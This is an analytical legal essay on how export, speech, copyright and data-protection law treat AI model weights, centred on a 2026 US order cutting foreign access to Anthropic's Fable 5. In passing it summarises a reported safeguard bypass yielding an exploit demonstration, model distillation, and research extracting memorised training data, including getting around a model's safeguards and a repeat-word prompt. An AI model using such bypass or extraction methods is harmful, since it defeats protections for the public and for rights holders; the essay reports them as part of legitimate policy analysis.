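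The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents. A French engineer with a green card could have kept using the models, while a colleague on a temporary work visa would have needed a licence, even if both worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

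The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such assessments were the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic said researchers from that center agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix.

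Commerce partly lifted the requirement on June 26 with a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, but it left the requirement in place for Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards. This made some sense because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

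On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier is separate from the main model, so a rule written only in terms of weights would have treated Fable 5 the same before and after the fix. It would also have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way.

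### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building its software on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. Its developers in Canada had lost access along with everyone else. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

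Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could send another company the same kind of letter.

Kessler told the committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate with the government's voluntary review of new models. On the day of the partial lifting, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the administration had in effect created a licensing system for new models, without agreed tests or thresholds. This fairly described the pressure on companies, but the legal basis for that pressure remains doubtful.

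### What Commerce relied on

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

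Neither fits an order covering every foreigner in the world particularly well. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about both in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later said that officials had not carried out an interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be true of letters under section 744.22(b), but it doesn't answer the members' question about the act.

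A letter from Commerce can add a licence requirement to an export, but it can't turn something into an export if it isn't one under the law. Commerce's power to stop a Canadian developer from using Fable 5 therefore depends on whether that use meets the definition of an export in the regulations.

### Technology, source code or object code

The regulations treat *technology*, *source code* and *object code* differently. Technology is information, such as a blueprint or a manual, that is necessary to develop, produce or use something. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer executes.

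| If weights are | Sending the file abroad | Giving the file to a foreign engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export | Deemed export |
| Source code | Export | Deemed export |
| Object code | Export | Not a deemed export |

(An export doesn't always need a licence. That depends on the item, the destination and the recipient.)

Weights fit best under "technology," because they are information necessary to use the separate program that multiplies them by the inputs. Without the weights, that program produces nonsense. The Bureau of Industry and Security also classed weights as technology, in entry 4E091. They are not source code, because nobody writes them and an engineer learns very little from reading them. They resemble object code in those respects, but a chip executes the program's instructions and doesn't execute the weights.

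A lawyer could still argue that the weights and program together are one piece of executable software. The 2025 preamble supports this argument by calling AI models "software programs". If a court agreed, Commerce could still control shipments of the weights abroad, but a laboratory would not need a licence to give them to foreign staff in San Francisco.

The June letter made the question harder by naming the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown calls this the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the regulations, technology has to be information for making or using some other item, and the letter didn't identify such an item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces it back to at least 1996, so it almost certainly doesn't refer to chatbots.

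Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as unlikely that Commerce could have used a listed classification instead, because the government had rescinded entry 4E091 in 2025. In fact, the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, but it would have been awkward for Commerce to cite a control it refused to enforce. The entry also covered only weights, so it would not have justified a limit on API access.

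### Why a deemed export needs a release

When a Canadian engineer opens a weights file in Virginia, nothing crosses a border. The deemed-export rule therefore applies only if the company has *released* technology or source code to the engineer, no matter how dangerous the technology is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* gives two ways technology or source code can be released. A foreign person may inspect an item, visually or otherwise, in a way that "reveals" it, or people may exchange it orally or in writing.

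This definition suits a blueprint better than a weights file. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years, so an engineer who scrolls through part of the file learns almost nothing. The access matters only if the engineer can copy the weights or load them into another computer. The bureau took a similar view of brief or partial access in a 2016 rule quoted in the Harvard Law Review. It wrote that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't either, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

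Under a separate provision, anyone who uses "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to release technology needs the same authorisation as for exporting it. If an American employee gives a contractor in Bangalore the key to the weights store and the contractor opens the files, the employee has released the weights. An API key also unlocks a server, but it is different because it only lets the holder send queries to the model.

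### What a user who sees only answers receives

A person who uses Fable 5 sees the text it produces but not its weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review concludes that calling such use a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". If it isn't a release, the Commerce Department had no authority to stop foreigners inside the United States from using the model.

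When a developer in Toronto queries a model hosted in Virginia, the Commerce Department doesn't need to rely on the deemed-export rule, because the server's reply crosses the border. But the reply contains only the model's output. The weights stay in Virginia, so the provider has not sent the model to Canada in any ordinary sense.

The bureau's own opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud is a service and falls outside the export regulations. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, the bureau added in 2011 that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' files. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) extended the first opinion to software that customers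 use online without downloading it. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on all three opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. An agency can reverse such opinions, but a court would expect it to explain why.

A hosted model's answers can reveal part of its weights if the API returns detailed numerical scores with them. In 2024, researchers used such scores to recover the last layer of some OpenAI models. A provider that returns these scores to foreign customers may therefore be releasing a small part of its weights, though it would reveal far less by returning only text.

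### Treating single answers as technology

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. Weights fit most easily into export law, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect laboratory staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, possibly including the people best able to fix the problem.

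Under a more original theory, the export could be a model's output. The export regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use such equipment or software, the answer could itself count as "technology" under the regulations. The provider plainly releases the answer to the user, so the government wouldn't have to show that the provider had released the model.

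Suppose foreign users receive 100 million answers a day from a model, and 1,000 of these would contain controlled information if nothing blocked them. A filter that stops 99% of those lets ten through. Under this theory, only those ten need licences. A total ban would stop them, but also more than 99.9 million harmless answers.

Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would need to justify such a ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The theory is therefore a better basis for requiring stronger filters than for shutting a model down. It is also limited because the export rules don't cover published information, and a model often repeats information from public websites.

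Harvard Law Review adds that the letter doesn't rely on this theory. The letter names the models but not any particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help someone make. Access to a model is also at most potential access to its future answers, and the bureau's 2016 rule did not count potential access as a release.

### The government's best arguments

Commerce can reply most directly by pointing to distillation. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's capability by training on its answers, keeping the file in Virginia protects less than it seems to. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody had raised the issue with it.

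Harvard Law Review compares using a hosted model to receiving object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is good but incomplete because, according to the US agencies' September advisory, Chinese companies have already carried out distillation on a large scale.

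Distillation depends on collecting a large volume of a model's outputs. One person reading 100,000 tokens a day would need 548 years to get through the 20 billion tokens that a campaign might collect. The risk is a much stronger reason to limit bulk accounts and check who controls them than to cut off a few developers in Canada. Even successful distillation doesn't reveal the original model's weights.

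Commerce can also defend applying the order worldwide, because a ban limited to users in China and Russia would be easy to evade through proxy services, which the same advisory accuses Chinese companies of using. But the letter left Americans free to use the models, and an American with a valid account can resell access too. Checking customers' identities would address the problem more directly than checking their nationality.

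The strongest argument is that officials could hardly wait a year for a new regulation if they sincerely believed that a public model could help a foreign intelligence service attack power grids. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for a military-intelligence concern. But the older rule on supporting military-intelligence services already covers help that involves no export, so Commerce could have used it to warn Anthropic about particular customers without stretching the word "release".

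Treating access as an export also creates problems that the letter doesn't mention. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of their engineers. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. If half of the foreign-born staff were, the ban would affect up to 35% of technical staff, which could still disrupt a laboratory.

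Graylin and Rosenwasser are more persuasive about foreign customers. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as a model that works across borders. Z.ai must have trained the model long before the letter, so only the advertising can have been a response to it. That advertising was probably effective with businesses that had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

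### Bills on remote access

Congress has been considering a clearer legal basis for controlling remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, on January 12, 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. FDD Action's June 25 endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), uses these chips as its example. But the definition in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers any "item" under US export jurisdiction, which could include a model. It applies when a foreign person accesses the item over a network from another location, if the Secretary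 of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk.

Under this definition, the foreign person doesn't have to be abroad, so a student from India who queries a model hosted in Virginia from a dormitory in Boston could be covered. The bill also doesn't define "access", so it's unclear whether asking a chatbot a question counts. Someone who asks a question doesn't control the weights the way someone who rents a chip controls what it computes. The reference to "use of the item" suggests that a question might be enough, but a bill meant to cover chatbots should name them.

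Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Mike Lawler, had said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). The bill and his statement are useful evidence of how people understood the law, but they aren't conclusive, because one chamber's vote doesn't change an existing statute and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

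After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins note. It and its Senate companion, S. 3519, were still pending in late June. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't become law by the time the new Congress begins in January 2027. The bureau's November 2026 rule is about renting computing power, so it doesn't settle whether a foreigner needs a licence to query a finished model.

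### China's line between service and deployment

Like the 2025 American rule, China's October 2026 draft would not restrict API access but would require a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad. The cases in the table involve a closed-weight model that every rule covers. "Home" means the United States for the American rules and China for the Chinese draft. The Jakarta customer has its headquarters in that city.

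| Case | 2025 US rule (removed) | June 2026 letter (withdrawn) | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer in Jakarta queries servers at home | No licence | Licence, as Anthropic read the letter | No licence |
| The provider runs the model on its own servers in Singapore | No licence if it met security conditions | Licence | Licence |
| The customer in Jakarta installs the weights on its own machines | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence | Licence |
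| A foreign employee opens the weights file at home | No licence at companies from the US or favoured countries | Licence | Probably no licence |

A customer in Jakarta might get identical answers from a server in Hangzhou and one in Singapore, but only hosting the model in Singapore would need a licence. This distinction is reasonable if the rule is meant to keep control of the file. A company can shut down its server in Hangzhou at any time, but a foreign court or government could seize a copy in Singapore, or a thief could steal it.

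China's approach gives much less protection against dangerous answers. The draft would restrict exports of AI-assisted techniques for finding software vulnerabilities, but a foreigner could apparently still use an API to ask a Chinese model to find vulnerabilities. American officials said their action in June responded to this danger. China has other laws for online services, and a government that takes this approach needs such laws to deal with misuse.

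US sanctions on Russia already restrict some "cloud-based services" by name, according to the Harvard Law Review. Because these rules regulate the service directly, they avoid the argument about what a release is. Commerce can't simply copy them, though, because they come from a different statute with its own exemption for informational materials.

### Tests for a drafter

A drafter can sort most cases by asking what each person is able to do with the weights file.

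1. **Who holds the file?** If a copy leaves the country, the law can treat that as an export even when the provider keeps control of it. This includes copies that a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft stores abroad for the developer. The rule can exempt an encrypted copy if nobody abroad has the key, as US export rules already do for some encrypted files.

2. **Who can copy it?** A foreign employee or contractor who can decrypt the weights and move them to another machine has received them, wherever that person is sitting. Someone who can only restart the server has not. The law should look at actual permissions, because two engineers with the same job title may have very different access. It can exempt vetted staff, as the 2025 rule exempted most employees.

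3. **Who can only query it?** Answering questions should not count as exporting the weights unless the answers let the user reconstruct a substantial part of them. Using the provider's fine-tuning service belongs here too, if the customer never receives the resulting file. A legislature that wants to restrict dangerous answers or bulk distillation should write a separate rule on providing access, which names the capability, the prohibited users or the volume that triggers it. A provider can then block a few accounts or requests without having to switch the model off for everyone.

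## How courts and regulators classify weights: speech, copies and personal data

AI security laws and export rules define weights as numbers. That definition is accurate but resolves few questions in other branches of law, because computers also store text, photographs, songs and medical records as numbers. Judges therefore have to look at what the numbers do or contain. If publishing weights is speech, the US Constitution limits the government's power to forbid it. If weights contain copies of songs, the songwriters can sue. If they contain personal data, people can demand that a company delete their data.

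### The encryption cases

Courts have not settled whether weights are speech under the First Amendment, and Legion LegalTech's suit over the June 2026 shutdown ended without a ruling. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition.

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography book and a diskette containing the book's source code. Officials allowed the book to be exported without a licence but required one for the diskette. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal court in Washington assumed that the code was speech and still upheld the restriction. The court found that the government restricted the diskette because foreigners could easily run the code, not because of the ideas in it.

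Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999, two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in California agreed with him that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They held that the licence requirement was a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no proper review by a court.

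*Bernstein* did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite it as if it had. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. The panel had also expressly left open whether object code gets the same protection.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does if the regulation passes *intermediate scrutiny*. Under that test, the regulation must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met the test.

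The government argued throughout that it controlled encryption software because of its function. In his 1996 order on encryption exports, President Clinton cited the software's "functional capacity" rather than its "informational value" as the reason for controlling it. He therefore told officials not to treat the software as "technology", the export category for information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did the opposite with weights, classing them as technology in entry 4E091. That was probably the best fit within export law, but it would have helped a challenger in court, because the government's own list treated weights as information. A drafter who wants to rely on the function argument should put it in the text, for example by stating that the rule controls weights because a computer can run them.

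### Whether weights are more like source code or a machine

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the main argument against a broad right to publish weights. It argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. On this view, the encryption cases don't help an AI developer much, even if *Bernstein* was right.

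Being unreadable can't be the whole reason to treat weights differently from speech, because nobody can read an MP3 file either, and a recorded song is plainly speech. A better distinction is that an MP3 file plays what a musician chose to record, while a weights file has no fixed message and can produce a recipe or a legal brief, depending on what the user types.

Rozenshtein's title also denies only a *general* right. Suppose a researcher publishes the toy loan model's three weights to show that it penalises applicants for the second input. Those weights communicate that finding to a human reader, and a court should protect them. A trillion weights can communicate something similar to researchers who study them with software, but most people who download a large model want to run it.

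Others base their arguments on the model's outputs. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects these outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The second reason relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court discussed how social media companies curate their feeds. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, uses the same case to argue for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive way of serving it.

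*Moody* is weaker support than this suggests. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer might differ if a company leaves its choices to an AI system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Even if a model's outputs are speech, a rule about weights restricts the tool used to produce them, but it can still be challenged under the First Amendment. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. A security rule covering every valuable trade secret would be hard to challenge on this ground, but one aimed only at language models might be vulnerable. The right to receive information matters most for foreign models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made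 Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A company that wants to download a Chinese open-weight model could cite that case, but it would first have to persuade a judge to treat the file as information rather than as a machine part.

The table applies each view to a law that requires a licence before anyone publishes a covered model's weights.

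| View of the law | Standard that follows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are machine instructions, not speech | Rational basis: a reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The law stands |
| Weights are partly expressive, like the source code in *Junger* | Intermediate scrutiny | The law could stand, if officials prove the danger and show that delay helps |
| The law targets what models say | Strict scrutiny | The law probably falls unless it is very narrow |
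| The licence is a prior restraint, as in *Bernstein* | Clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt court review | The law falls without those safeguards |

Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on large models, because they have already applied it to code that both communicates and performs a function. The government would then need evidence that the restriction works. Comparable open models tend to appear within months, so officials would have to defend the law as a useful way to delay the danger rather than prevent it.

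A rule's legal risk also depends on what triggers it. A threshold of 10^26 training operations applies regardless of a model's output, but a test of whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent depends on the content of its answers, which is an argument for strict scrutiny. The second rule is therefore at greater legal risk, even though it is better aimed. However, preventing chemical attacks is about as compelling an interest as a government can have.

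### A licence built to survive either answer

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections. Lawmakers don't have to wait for the courts to settle the question before adding them.

The classic list of protections comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period. To block it for longer, the censor must go to court and prove the case, and the court must rule quickly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules fell short of these requirements.

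Ordinary export licensing would do poorly under this standard today. The regulations set a 90-day target for resolving applications but no time limit once a dispute reaches the President. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although courts can still hear constitutional claims.

A scheme based on *Freedman* could give the agency 30 days to test a model and another 60 to win a court order. Without an order, the developer could publish on day 91. The government would lose little by using this scheme if courts later decide that weights aren't speech, and the scheme would have a good chance of surviving if they decide that they are. Its main drawback is that officials would have to prove within weeks, perhaps with classified evidence, that a model nobody has yet misused is dangerous. The clause proposed earlier, which requires 60 days' notice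 but no permission, is legally safer because publication doesn't depend on an official's decision. It still delays publication, so a court could examine it as a burden on speech.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Copyright law raises the separate question of whether the same file contains someone else's work. Two courts answered it a week apart in November 2025 and seemed to disagree.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging that it had scraped millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) records that Getty dropped its claim over the training before the judge decided the case, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts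 in question.

The remaining copyright claim was about importing the weights. Under section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that making the weights involved copying its photographs, so Stability would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had made them in the United Kingdom. But Getty did not argue that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any. Its claim therefore depended on the judge accepting that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy.

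Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, writing in a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the weights were not an infringing copy, did not store one, and were purely the product of patterns learned in training. She did accept that a model can in principle be an "article", as the law firm CMS notes. An importer therefore can't avoid the act merely because weights are intangible.

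The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model, and the answer could affect software generally (Mondaq quotes her reasons). According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of the statute, so it is poorly suited to deciding how much of its training data a model retains.

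### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies in the Munich Regional Court over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data. As evidence of memorisation, GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked the chatbot questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and it returned the lyrics with some alterations.

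The lawyers had told some of the chatbots that they were experts who knew every lyric by heart. That instruction made these chatbots more likely to recite lyrics, but it contained no lyrics, so the words must have come from the model.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and don't store particular pieces of training data. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the parameters (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that the details of how memorisation works didn't matter. Nobody had to identify a particular block of numbers that held a particular song.

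Section 16 of the German Copyright Act covers making copies by any method, whether temporary or permanent. The court held that a work broken up into parameters is still a copy if people can make it perceptible again, even indirectly. Germany's exception for text and data mining allowed OpenAI to copy works while assembling the training data, but did not cover memorisation in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because simple questions were enough to produce them. Responsibility could shift to a user who deliberately provoked an infringing answer.

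The order separately forbids reproducing the lyrics "in the model" and reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. An output filter would therefore satisfy only the second ban. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before Munich's higher court in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The same Munich chamber extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026. It ordered Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, to stop storing six works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model", as PPC Land describes the order. Suno had trained the model in the United States, but the court found copies on servers in Germany. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*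 (2026).

The comparison works well for a song that the model can recite but poorly for the model as a whole. Someone who saves a photograph as a JPEG means to store that photograph, whereas a developer usually wants the model to generalise, and memorisation is a side effect. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik criticises the OpenAI ruling on this ground, arguing that it stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception for data mining. The criticism has some merit, because the court recorded that researchers have no complete method for preventing memorised output, so a developer could train lawfully on lawful copies and still end up with an unlawful file. But a songwriter's loss is the same whether or not the developer meant to store the song, and infringement under German law doesn't generally depend on intent.

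### How much the weights remember

A model is far too small to hold everything it has read. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that language models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that makes

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits}$$

or about 3.6 gigabytes. If the developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the capacity works out at 0.002 bits per token.

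A song is much smaller by comparison. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes at most 17 bits, so a song of 300 tokens takes at most 5,100 bits, which about 1,400 weights can store. The model can't store its whole training set, but it has ample room for nine songs that appeared on hundreds of websites.

Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this book by book. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They looked for passages where that probability was above one half, which takes an average probability of 98.6% for each token:

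$$0.986^{50} \approx 0.5$$

A model that gave each correct token a 20% chance, a respectable figure for ordinary prose, would produce the whole passage about once in 10^35 attempts, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation for a match of this length.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. On these figures, the weights file contains a large part of the Harry Potter book and almost nothing of Kadrey's. Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in an American suit against Meta over Llama's training, in which the judge never considered whether the weights themselves were copies.

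Image models are uneven in the same way. The first version of Stable Diffusion had about a billion weights and was trained on roughly 2 billion images. At two bytes per weight, that leaves about one byte per image, too little to store a single pixel in standard colour. Yet Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered 94 near-copies after trying the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data. The London judge's description is wrong for those 94 images, though it fits nearly all of the 350,000.

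Hosted models are harder to test because safeguards can hide what the weights contain. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue, which doesn't show that the rest is missing from its weights.

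### Whether London and Munich conflict

The Freelance overstates the conflict between the Suno ruling and the London one when it calls them directly contradictory. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its photographs, while GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. A British judge with GEMA's evidence could find that the weights contain a copy, since the British act also treats electronic storage as copying. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* likewise points out that importers are safe under the London ruling only if the weights don't store the work in question.

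The two courts still took different approaches. The London judge described weights in general terms, as the product of learned patterns, while the Munich judges considered particular works and treated the form of storage as irrelevant. A learned pattern can also be a stored copy, because a pattern that fixes every word of a song is a copy of the song. Given the evidence about memorisation, the Munich approach is better, provided that courts apply it work by work and don't infer from nine songs that a model contains all its training data.

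American courts could rule either way on whether model weights are copies of the works used in training. American law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive a work "directly or with the aid of a machine", which is consistent with the Munich reasoning. In 2024, a California judge in *Andersen v. Stability AI* let artists pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works, but did not decide whether it does.

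The EU's top court may settle part of the question for Germany. The Munich court referred to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, on related points. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini. Such opinions don't bind the court, and even if Google is liable for an answer, the weights aren't necessarily a copy.

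### Personal data: two European starting points

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no such information, because training breaks names into tokens and turns the relationships between them into weights, leaving no record of an individual. In its view, storing a model is therefore not processing personal data, and people can exercise their GDPR rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. The authority also argued that unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

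The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different line that December in Opinion 28/2024. It found that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions:

1. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
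2. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

The assessment covers all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, looking at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it tested the model against known attacks, and who can get access. A model designed to give out information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous. If a developer processed the data unlawfully, an authority can order corrective measures, up to deleting the model.

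These two positions do conflict, because both concern whether a stored model can be personal data. The measurements favour the Board. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it recite its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and 16.9% of the generations they checked contained memorised personal details. Hamburg's authority had argued that such attacks could take disproportionate effort. Two hundred dollars is not a disproportionate effort. (OpenAI has since restricted that prompt.)

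Hamburg's view has a practical advantage, though. Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's private phone number. The provider can immediately add a filter that blocks the number. Removing it from the weights may require further training, which might not work. If every such complaint applied to the weights, a developer might have to alter its model thousands of times a year. But the filter protects her only while the model stays on the provider's servers.

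The Board also gives no figure for "insignificant" and doesn't settle whether to judge the risk per person or for the whole model. Suppose the training data includes the phone numbers of 500 million people, and an attacker has a one in 10 million chance of extracting any given person's number. The risk to each person is tiny, but the attacker can expect to find about 50 numbers.

### Later decisions on personal data

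The Board's opinions aren't court judgments, but the Board can adopt a binding decision if a national authority departs from one. The most relevant ruling since then is *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's top court decided in September 2025. An EU agency had sent comments from a failed bank's shareholders to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people it relates to.

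If this reasoning applies to weights, whether they count as personal data could depend on who holds the file. A developer with the training data can check which names and numbers are real, but a dentist who downloads the same model to write appointment letters can't easily do so. The analogy is imperfect because a memorised passage may include the person's name along with the number, in which case the dentist needs no code to identify them.

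In May 2025, a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users. The case concerned the use of personal data for training, so it doesn't establish that the resulting weights contain none. A company with a lawful reason to train on personal data can still have legal duties over any that the model memorises.

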